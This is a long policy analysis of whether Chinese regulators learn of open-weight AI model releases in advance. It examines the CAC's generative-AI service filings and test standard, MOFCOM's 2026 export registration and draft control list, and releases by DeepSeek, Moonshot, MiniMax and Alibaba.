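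Beijing city officials have cut the average filing time from about four months to two by giving applicants individual guidance. The two-month figure comes from a city press conference in February 2026, relayed in a translated news flash, GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is long compared with the ten days' public notice of the Kimi K3 weights. A lab that files a wholly new service thus gives the CAC more notice than any party branch or shareholder is likely to.

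Officials can also refuse a filing, which keeps the service from the Chinese public. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local CAC officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with long series of questions, many of them about political topics and Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months. The public notices list only the services that passed, so outsiders can't tell how often officials refuse or what they object to.

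### 1,245 services

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). Companies filed about a quarter of the latest total through the city of Beijing, where the count was 325 on 28 October (Qianlong, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

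ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the total counts services, not models or companies. One company can file several services, and several services can run on one model. The register is a good guide to which AI products the Chinese public can use, but it shows little about what the labs have built.

The pace of filing has also picked up. Officials completed 48 national filings in January and February 2026, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but at this rate officials probably can't spend long on any one model, and most of what they know about it must come from the company's own documents.

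### What the tests look for

The standard that companies test against took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It is formally only a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it.

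An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, endangering health |
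| Unfitness for sensitive uses | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, which cover political and other prohibited content and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on the first two groups. The company can choose the remaining 870. It also has to keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

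At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any filtering. Some of the behavior needed to pass the test therefore remains in the weights when a lab publishes them, which fits Webster's observation that Chinese models carry a degree of political discipline with them. The keyword list and the monitoring of users by staff apply only to the service.

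A model can't pass by refusing all political questions. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A Chinese lab therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers about the Party, which is harder than training it to refuse and is probably a good part of the work of filing.

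The 31 risks do not include cyberattacks or help with making weapons. A careful tester could put a request for malicious code under "other content prohibited by laws", one of the eight items in the first group. But a company could meet every minimum without asking any such question.

The standard's clauses about hacking are there to protect the model from being hacked. Companies must watch for malicious inputs, fix vulnerabilities in the software they train with and check the model for backdoors. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". CSET's translators chose "safety" because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse.

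Even if this kind of test included cyberattack questions, it would measure whether a model refuses rather than what it can do. A chatbot that declines to break into a company's mail server scores well, but the official still doesn't know whether it could have done it. This matters for open weights because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model until it stops declining. A government worried about published weights needs to know what the model can do without its refusals, and testers usually find that out by switching them off and running the model on practice networks.

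DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, but Z.ai and Moonshot did not. Officials and at least some labs have therefore discussed in detail how to test a model. Given the labs' involvement, it is unsurprising that a commercial lab can pass the tests. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter demands, such as keeping all personal information out of the training data unless people have consented to its use, when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new versions so fast.

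### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese government has added several rules for AI services since the start of 2025. All of them concern services or their output.

- Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content according to a mandatory standard.
- Since 15 July 2026, special measures have covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* sets out both changes.
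- In July 2026 the CAC announced the filing of seven services that run on the phone itself, as the law firm Merits & Tree noted in its monthly digest *人工智能月刊* (2026). Three more followed in September, one of them from StepFun, according to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026).

The phone services are the closest the system comes to open weights, because the model is on a device that the company doesn't control. The standard therefore requires the company to keep a connection to the phone. Users must activate the service through an official channel, a module on the phone must check the output against keywords and keep logs, and the company must send security updates whenever the phone is online. StepFun has to meet these conditions for its phone assistant, but it could not meet them for a model whose weights it has published, such as Step 3.7 Flash, because it has no connection to the people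 who downloaded them.

The same Merits & Tree digest reports that the NDRC wants to speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could extend the filing requirement to published weights, but the NDRC is unlikely to sponsor a strict version because it had wanted the interim measures to leave room for economic growth.

### Uploading weights without a service

The standard defines a generative AI service as the use of the technology to generate content for the public, and a provider as someone who offers this through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means. Weights posted on Hugging Face generate nothing until someone runs them, so on a plain reading a lab that uploads them isn't providing a service. That reading would hardly change if the lab uploaded them to a Chinese site. A company that downloads the weights and opens a chatbot with them has to file.

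What the CAC receives through the filing before the weights are public depends on the order in which the lab does things.

| What the lab does | What the CAC receives before the upload |
|---|---|
| Files a new service, launches it, then uploads the weights | The full application and test access, typically two months or more ahead |
| Puts a new model into a service it has already filed, then uploads | Perhaps nothing, since the standard asks only for a new in-house assessment |
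| Uploads first and opens a service later | Nothing, unless the application is already under way |
| Uploads and never offers a service in China | Nothing |

The second row probably describes most releases by the well-known labs, which already run chatbots in China. The standard calls for them to have a procedure for repeating their in-house safety assessment after important updates, but not to send anyone the result. Officials may expect more in practice. But the CAC's notice for September and October records a change to the filing details of only one service, out of more than a thousand. The number would be far higher if every new model version led to an amended filing, unless companies were filing new versions as new services, which would put them among the 133 new filings.

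Labs have a commercial incentive to file their models even when they don't have to. A Chinese company that builds an app on a filed model can use the quick local registration, and it has to show its users the model's name and filing number. A model without a number is therefore harder to sell in China. The incentive is strongest for Alibaba, which earns money from Chinese cloud customers, and weakest for a lab that mainly hopes to win developers abroad. But customers in either case don't need the model to be filed by the day its weights are released.

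DeepSeek and MiniMax completed an export registration in October 2026, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. This registration is a separate duty to MOFCOM and does not change what the CAC receives.

### DeepSeek's R1 and its place on the list

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's service was on the CAC's list of services that had completed filing by 31 March 2025. The public record therefore shows only that the service completed filing no later than ten weeks after the weights were published.

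The filing was very probably for an older model. At the earlier average of four months, an application that succeeded by the end of March would have gone in by the end of November 2024, about when the R1 preview went online and a month before V3 came out. To get R1 itself approved before the upload, DeepSeek would have had to apply around 20 September, two months before it released even a preview. Some applications must take less time than average, so this isn't proof.

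R1's release on 20 January did not depend on the filing. If officials finished reviewing it before then, they had almost certainly tested an earlier DeepSeek model, and the company later added a much stronger one to the same chatbot. If they finished afterward, people around the world had already downloaded R1.

Kimi K3 is a less clear case, because the online service came before the weights. Filing currently takes two months on average, so a new application for K3 would have reached officials by about mid-May 2026. The CAC would then have had better notice than the rest of Beijing. But Moonshot already had a chatbot in China and could have changed the model behind it instead. No public record gives a date for a K3 filing.

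### Who in China tests for cyberattack

Several Chinese public bodies have the staff to test a model for dangerous abilities. They include the national computer emergency response team, which deals with cyberattacks, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, both of which helped draft the standard. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is another candidate. Any of them could take a model's weights and test how well it finds software vulnerabilities.

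No public record from 2025 or 2026 shows that one of them did this before a release. The most relevant published tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it reported how leading Chinese and American models did on cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and several other dangers. No model crossed the lower of its two warning lines for cyberattack. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, began publishing its own comparisons that November. Both tested models that were already out, with the access any outsider could get. They had no mandate to examine a model before its release and no power over what the developers did next. The 2025 results are also weak evidence about models as strong as K3.

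Foreign governments have published more about some Chinese models than Chinese regulators have. The preliminary American and British assessment of K3 that Webster cites appeared in July 2026, the month the model came out. If the CAC or the Ministry of Public Security had a similar assessment, it has not published it.

Beijing may well have tested K3 without saying so. Security agencies rarely publish this kind of work, so the lack of any announcement is only modest evidence that no test took place. A secret test before release would need the weights, or at least access to the model without its refusals, and somebody at the lab would have to arrange that. The filing gives officials neither. They could also have downloaded K3 on 27 July and tested it that evening, with full access and without asking Moonshot, but the result could no longer have affected the release.

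## What did the export registration of October 2026 change?

The service filing covers what people in China can use. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology introduced a procedure for technology that leaves the country, as published weights do when someone abroad downloads them. Companies must register with a central ministry before they export. How much Beijing can learn this way about open-weight releases depends on which models the procedure covers and whether uploading weights counts as exporting them.

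### One duty in force and one list in draft

In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), usually known as Announcement 48, the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export catalogue. The document also introduced the export registration, which took effect the same day and will last until the revised catalogue comes into force.

The draft list defines what companies must register. The draft does not require a company that exports one of the 40 technologies today to get a new licence, but the company does have to register. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) warns companies not to treat the proposed bans as law, and not to ignore the registration because the list is only a draft.

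The firm counts six AI technologies whose export the draft would forbid and 17 that it would restrict. CSET, which also translated the existing catalogue, explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, while exports of a restricted one go through a review under other regulations. The catalogue already covers some AI technology. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Business Times.

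The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), noted that the consultation had ended and still called the additions proposed. Two law firms' notes posted in the first days of December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), also treat the list as a draft, although the lawyers may have written them some weeks earlier. No final list seems to have appeared by early December. The last large revision took about a year from draft to final version, so the interim registration could easily last well into 2027.

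Chinese companies already had to register contracts for exporting unrestricted technology, so trade officials could know about a lab that licensed a model to a foreign customer. The interim duty applies before the export, whether or not there is a contract. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a similar duty. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting better data before it decides what to license, which fits MOFCOM's stated purpose.

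### What a company has to register

A company must register a listed technology before any of the following happens:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property.
2. It authorises someone abroad to use technology that is in China, for instance by licensing it.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party, as in Meta's attempt to buy Manus.
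4. MOFCOM has told companies, by notice or similar means, to register some other situation.

Exports that had begun but not finished on 16 October also count, so a lab with a current foreign licence has to check whether it still owes the customer any deliveries.

The company enters its own details and the recipient's, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the deal's expected value. ChinaTalk found that the form attached to the announcement also has fields for a technology code, the end user, a secrecy grade and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. A company that sends several technologies to one recipient at once can list them all on one form.

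The published items resemble those in other trade paperwork, and they do not include safety test results, benchmark scores or a copy of the model. MOFCOM has left the exact requirements to its online system, so companies may see further questions there, but nobody has reported any about safety.

The announcement sets no minimum time between registering and exporting, so a lab could do both on the same day. It also does not describe any decision that officials would make on a registration. A legal analysis in National Law Review (2026) calls the procedure a filing before export, not an approval, and notes that it does not replace any other authorisation a company may need.

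Companies also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to the press, which IT之家 reprinted. If a lab wrongly decides that its model isn't covered, whether by mistake or for convenience, it sends MOFCOM nothing, and nothing alerts the ministry to the omission. Officials have a better chance of catching an unregistered export of solar equipment, because a furnace has to pass through customs and a model file doesn't. Companies in doubt can ask either ministry for advice, but a lab that asks whether its next model is covered also tells that ministry about the model.

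### Which large models the draft covers

The draft would restrict the core technology of the largest and best models. Besides the weights, this means key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, the architecture design, and methods for training the model or running it more efficiently. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- Compute: training took at least 10^26 calculations.
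- Size: the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Ranking: the model is in the global top ten, at the time of export, in a public evaluation.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's frontier AI law use the same compute threshold. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold.

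The size threshold has more effect. By ChinaTalk's count, four Chinese models since mid-2024 exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek and Z.ai have not reached that size, but both have models near or above 1 trillion parameters and could well do so with their next releases.

How would the tests apply to a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^25 calculations, and to one of 2.4 trillion?

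| Test | 1.6 trillion parameters | 2.4 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 calculations | Not met | Makes no difference |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Not met | Met |
| Global top ten | Depends on the ranking and the date | Makes no difference |
| Result | Covered only if it ranks high enough | Covered |

The larger model can be covered without an unusual amount of training because it uses a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the network for each token (a word fragment). In Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as the name indicates, about 95 billion of the 2.4 trillion parameters are active at once. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, training took 6 × 9.5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13, or about 1.7 × 10^25 calculations. With all 2.4 trillion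 parameters active, it would have taken about 4.3 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold. Labs short of chips have good reason to use this design, and a rule based on compute alone would miss their models. However, as ChinaTalk notes, a lab can choose the number of parameters, so it could stop just short of 2 trillion.

The smaller model's status depends entirely on the ranking test, which is vague. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms. Any of several measures can count, including overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. The draft doesn't name a ranking, and the rankings differ.

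Which models the rule covers depends heavily on which list officials use, as the rankings on Arena show. Arena is a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In the week of the announcement, Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model overall, in 16th place, but it was tenth in coding, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 11th in coding, one point behind K3. That gap is well within the margins of error, which were 7 points for K3 and 18 for MiMo, but on that list it would have put K3 inside the rule and left MiMo outside. Five weeks later the best Chinese model was 22nd overall, while Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max was ninth in front-end coding, the building of web pages (ITHome, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). A 1.6-trillion-parameter model from a good Chinese lab would therefore probably fall outside the rule if officials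 looked only at overall rankings, but could easily be covered if any specialised ranking is enough.

The ranking test has another weakness for open weights. Arena lists a model only after it has collected enough votes, and other public evaluators also need access first. A lab that announces a model and uploads its weights on the same day has no public ranking when it decides whether to register. If it opens an online service first, as Moonshot did with K3, it may have a ranking before it releases the weights. The test is most likely to miss a model below 2 trillion parameters that is released without warning.

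### The entries about data and hacking

Some models could be on the draft list because of their training data rather than their size or rank. The draft would forbid the export of models of any size trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the category below it. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model trained on important data would be exempt if the data were lawfully public, or if they made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the lab met further conditions, such as making sure that the model does not reproduce them.

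Two entries concern hacking, which the CAC's testing standard leaves out. The draft would restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities that reach certain benchmarks. It would also prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and disguise it to avoid detection, if the technology meets specified thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises both entries.

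These entries seem aimed at specialised tools, but a strong general model can also find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. A lab can't know whether its model reaches a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities unless it runs the test, so the draft, unlike the service filing, gives labs a reason to measure a dangerous ability before release. But a lab whose model falls short has nothing to register under that entry and doesn't have to show anyone the result.

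### Easier to publish than to sell

Once the list is final, MOFCOM's treatment of a restricted model would differ a great deal depending on how the lab reaches foreign users, according to the ministry's answers to the press.

| What the lab does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use it through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence |
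| Puts a "lightweight" version on users' own devices | No export licence, though MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight" |
| Runs it on the lab's own cloud servers abroad | Possibly an automatic licence, if the risk is relatively controllable |
| Hands the weights to one foreign customer | An ordinary export licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | An automatic licence |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the list |

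The authorities examine applications for an ordinary licence and can refuse them. The exporter needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it negotiates in earnest or signs a contract, and then the licence itself. For open-source releases, MOFCOM promised automatic licences and similar measures that would "basically" allow export as soon as the company reports it (*jibao jichu*), according to Xinhua. Global Times translates the phrase as "immediate approval upon filing". Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that none of these measures is in force before the final list, and National Law Review adds that the ministries still have to define the procedures and eligibility.

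The draft is therefore stricter about giving a model to one foreign company than about releasing it to the whole world. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them, because a single customer can be identified and held to a contract. A private sale may give Chinese technology to a competitor, while an open release attracts developers around the world, which Beijing wants to encourage. ChinaTalk likewise places the frontier-model entry among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, and the hacking entries among those that mainly protect state security.

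The conveniences do not cover prohibited technologies. Once the list took effect, a lab could not lawfully publish a model that counted as malicious-code technology. This is the only part of the draft that could completely rule out an open release, and the lab would still be the first to judge whether it applied.

The AI part of the list does not cover technology that is already public. Kimi K3 is far above the size threshold, but Moonshot published its weights in July, so anyone may pass them on. National Law Review warns that the exemption does not cover a first release, because the weights are not yet public. Officials therefore have only one chance to apply the controls to each covered model, just before its release. ChinaTalk expects companies to rush to release models above the thresholds before the rule is final. They have little reason to hurry if automatic licences really are automatic,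 but a lab may prefer not to rely on conditions that haven't been written yet.

### Is an upload an export?

The automatic licence for open-source releases is part of the future list. For now, Announcement 48 does not directly state whether a lab must register before uploading weights. It mentions open source only to exempt what is already public.

The strongest reason to think that a first upload must be registered is that any authorisation of foreign use must be registered, and an open licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises everyone. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of a registrable export, though they seem to have commercial deals in mind and leave open source to the second part of their article. MOFCOM also described open-sourcing AI technology as a technology export when it promised automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that the form has a field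 for exports made without a contract, which it thinks may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group.

However, most of the form does not suit an upload. It requires a recipient, a destination and an expected value. For an upload to Hugging Face, the recipient is anyone with an internet connection, the destination is every country and the value is zero. Officials who had open weights mainly in mind would probably have designed a different form. They also did not list publication among the situations that require registration. On 20 November, Akin concluded that it remained unsettled which technologies and activities companies must register.

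A lab may also be able to avoid the duty by first uploading its weights to ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, and then arguing that they were already public when it posted them to Hugging Face. MOFCOM would probably reject this argument because it would leave the rule with almost nothing to cover, but the announcement does not exclude it.

A first upload of a covered model probably has to be registered. A cautious lab would register even if it didn't have to, since the form is short and the lab may later need the ministry's goodwill. MOFCOM could settle the question at any time, because it has reserved the power to add further situations by notice. It apparently had not done so by late November, which suggests that being told about open releases was not its most urgent concern, or that labs were already registering without being asked.

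### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The only public evidence that any lab has registered comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Late on Thursday 22 October, it announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration since the policy came out. In The Business Times' version, they had also completed "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use". In the translation in Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, they had obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds much more like permission. The headlines of both reports described approval or clearance, but the policy provides for neither, and the automatic licences for open source did not exist yet.

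The post suggests that officials were treating open-sourcing as something companies had to report, which makes it the best practical evidence on the disputed question of uploads. It was also written to reassure foreign users that AI companies could carry on business as usual. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, and Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the claim.

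Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that the account omitted the models or versions concerned, the destination countries and any individual authorisation documents. Without the models' names, outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry learned of a coming release or received a form about a model people had been using for months.

The choice of companies makes this harder to guess. Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax had a model on ChinaTalk's list of those above 2 trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold. Moonshot and Alibaba, which do have models of that size, do not appear in the post. Several explanations are possible:

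- The companies thought that one of their models ranked in the global top ten on some measure. Worldwide usage would be a plausible one for DeepSeek.
- They had foreign licences already running on 16 October and registered the unfinished part.
- They were preparing larger models. Only in this case would MOFCOM have received real advance notice of something new.
- They registered out of caution, or because an official suggested it, whether or not the list covered them.

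By November, Arena's front-end list included a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash marked 1017, which probably stands for 17 October, the day after the registration began. If DeepSeek registered that version before releasing it, the ministry had about a day's notice of a minor update. But V4.1 Flash was only 23rd on the list, so DeepSeek may not have had to register it.

The speed is more informative, because it suggests that officials checked the forms without seriously examining the models. MOFCOM published the announcement at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and the post appeared the following Thursday, so both companies had finished within four working days, unless they filled in forms over the weekend. That is plenty of time to check a form for missing entries, but a serious examination of one large model takes longer, and the American scheme allows up to 30 days for it. Officials might have tested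 the models earlier, but no account of their meetings with the labs mentions it.

### Notice without a review

Unlike the other channels, the registration obliges a lab to tell a central ministry about a particular technology before it goes abroad. If a lab has to register a first release, MOFCOM should learn which technology is leaving and who is exporting it. If the lab regards its model as outside the list, MOFCOM learns nothing. This is probably the case for many open releases, since a model of 1 or 1.5 trillion parameters is on the list only if it ranks in some top ten or falls under one of the entries on data, agents or hacking.

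The notice can also arrive too late to be useful, since a lab may register an hour before the upload. Officials who wanted to test a model would need to know weeks ahead, and they would have to ask the lab for the weights, because labs don't submit them when they register.

Officials who disliked what they read would need another way to stop the release. The Foreign Trade Law has long allowed MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily ban the export of a specific technology even if it is not in the catalogue. It would be difficult to use that power against one lab's model within hours, and a phone call to the founder would be quicker. The registration helps with either by giving officials a name and perhaps a little time.

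The registration therefore gives the government notice of some models, without a review. Whether it becomes a review depends largely on the conditions the ministries attach to automatic licences for open-source releases. They could, for example, require a report on the model's hacking abilities with each application and refuse an automatic licence to a lab whose results looked alarming. The lab would then have to apply for an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. That would be close to a pre-release review for models above the thresholds, and it would need no new law. MOFCOM is unlikely to intend this for its first final list, given the promise of export "as soon as reported".

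## Has advance knowledge ever delayed or changed a release?

MOFCOM learns about some models through the export registration, but the registration gives it no say over them. If advance knowledge matters in practice, some models should have come out late, changed or not at all. There is no public case of Chinese officials stopping or postponing an open-weight release because of what the model could do. They may have delayed one DeepSeek model in 2025 for a different reason, and official signals probably helped persuade several labs to cut their models' hacking abilities in autumn 2026.

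### How much warning came before each release

DeepSeek gave almost no warning in 2025. On 24 March it put the weights of an updated V3 on Hugging Face with a nearly empty description page, and announced the update the next day. It released an update to R1 in much the same way at the end of May. In August the first files of V3.1 appeared about two days before the announcement. An official who relied on company announcements would have learned of each model after people had begun downloading it.

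| Release | Weights published | Public warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 update | March 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Press reports from February at the latest |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Ten days |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | October 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Twelve days |

The only delay with a reported official cause is that of R2, the expected successor to DeepSeek's R1. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and a launch planned for May slipped. If the report is right, the state delayed the release, probably by months, but only as a side effect of its chip policy. The officials who gave this advice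 must have known that a new model was coming, and nothing suggests that they were worried about its capabilities.

The Financial Times reported on 28 February 2026 that Huawei and Cambricon had early access to DeepSeek's V4, according to Nye and Sun, writing on 20 March. DeepSeek released the model in April, so anyone in Beijing who read the foreign press could have known for at least a month beforehand that V4 existed and was nearly ready. No report describes an official asking about it.

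On 8 July, just after news of MOFCOM's meetings with the labs came out, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, because models such as GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the frontier. Nine days later, Moonshot launched K3 as a service and promised to release the weights. If anyone at the ministry had wanted to pause open releases while the rules were under discussion, Moonshot had given them ten days to do so.

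### Releases since the registration began

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, which the company called a minor update, late in the afternoon of 17 October, the day after the registration duty began. DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The version it updated has 552 billion parameters, far below the draft's size threshold, so the company may well have decided it had nothing to register. Either way, it is hard to believe that an official examined the model in that one day, on a Saturday.

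Public notice of a release can be vague. In its September announcement of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that their requests for the older V4-Pro would go to the new model "until V4.1-Pro launches", without giving a date. Everyone, including MOFCOM, could therefore know that the larger V4.1-Pro was coming, but not when.

MiniMax has supplied the best evidence of advance notice. On 23 October it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed export registration for several models, some recently released and some it expected to release (reported in 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026)). The registration covered both open-source publication and licensing abroad. The notice is also better evidence of registration than the Yuyuan Tantian social media post, because a listed company is liable for false statements to investors.

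A central ministry received notice of particular MiniMax models before their release. MiniMax did not name the models in the notice, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead the ministry heard or whether it asked questions. MiniMax presented the result to investors as good news, which suggests it did not see the procedure as an obstacle.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most useful case. Moonshot launched it as a service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported at the time. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot released them on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so the draft, with its threshold of 2 trillion, plainly covers it. A registration duty was already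 in force and officials had twelve days' public notice, but the release went ahead on schedule. The public record does not show whether Moonshot registered the model.

### Why Alibaba kept its best model closed

Twelve days after Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, without releasing its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. It also looks like the first of the two warning signs Webster proposed in July, that labs stop publishing their top product.

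There is some reason to suspect official influence. The public consultation on the export list closed the day before the launch, and Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes the decision alongside a series of government signals about the risks of AI. But it does not report an order, or a conversation between Alibaba and an official about the weights. Neither does The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, which mentions tighter security measures in the model and promises of smaller open versions.

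The commercial explanation is stronger. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and it can charge for a model that nobody else can run. It had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before MOFCOM's meetings, although Transpacifica dates the first closed flagship to shortly before V4's release in April 2026. Other labs' open releases made Alibaba's spring decision look like a business one. K3.1 Pro does the same for the autumn decision, because its developer faced the same draft rules in the same month with a model of similar size and still published it.

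The draft may still have made the choice easier. Under MOFCOM's proposals, selling access to a model over the internet needs no export licence, whereas publishing the model needs an automatic one, on conditions nobody has written yet. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the draft would cover every future flagship of that size. A large company that deals with many regulators might reasonably prefer to sell access instead of publishing, even if nobody asked it to.

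### Why a release that goes ahead proves little

When a lab publishes a strong model and no official reacts, outsiders can't tell whether officials had reviewed and approved it, had known about it and not cared, or found out from the news.

A list of published models can't include one that officials blocked, so counting releases reveals little. Public promises are better evidence, because outsiders would notice a broken one. DeepSeek promised open weights for R1, Moonshot promised them for K3 and K3.1 Pro, and all three were released. If a secret review blocked one model in ten, the chance of all three passing would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If it blocked one in three, the chance would still be about 30 percent. The three kept promises are therefore weak evidence against a review that rarely blocks models and only modest evidence against a strict one. Labs may also avoid making promises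 about models they expect to cause trouble.

Webster has argued in two ways from the fact that Beijing has not limited open releases, and his July version is the stronger one. He argued then that the government had the regulatory power to impose limits, so their absence suggested that officials were not worried enough to do so. This holds up because by mid-2026 everyone in Beijing who followed AI knew that Chinese labs published their best models, and the government didn't need warning of any particular release to end the practice.

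In August Webster applied the argument to DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose release he thought Beijing had found tolerable. This also assumes that officials knew of each model beforehand and understood what it could do. They plausibly knew of V4 and K3, because the press had reported on both, but there is no public evidence that they understood what any of the three could do.

Webster was probably right that Beijing could tolerate K3. When MOFCOM published its draft in October, K3's weights had been public for eleven weeks, and any government laboratory could have examined them. The ministry still proposed automatic licences for publishing models of that size, which officials would hardly have done if they regarded K3 as a dangerous mistake. But the draft is only evidence of what officials thought in October, so it doesn't show what they knew on 26 July, the day before the weights went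 up.

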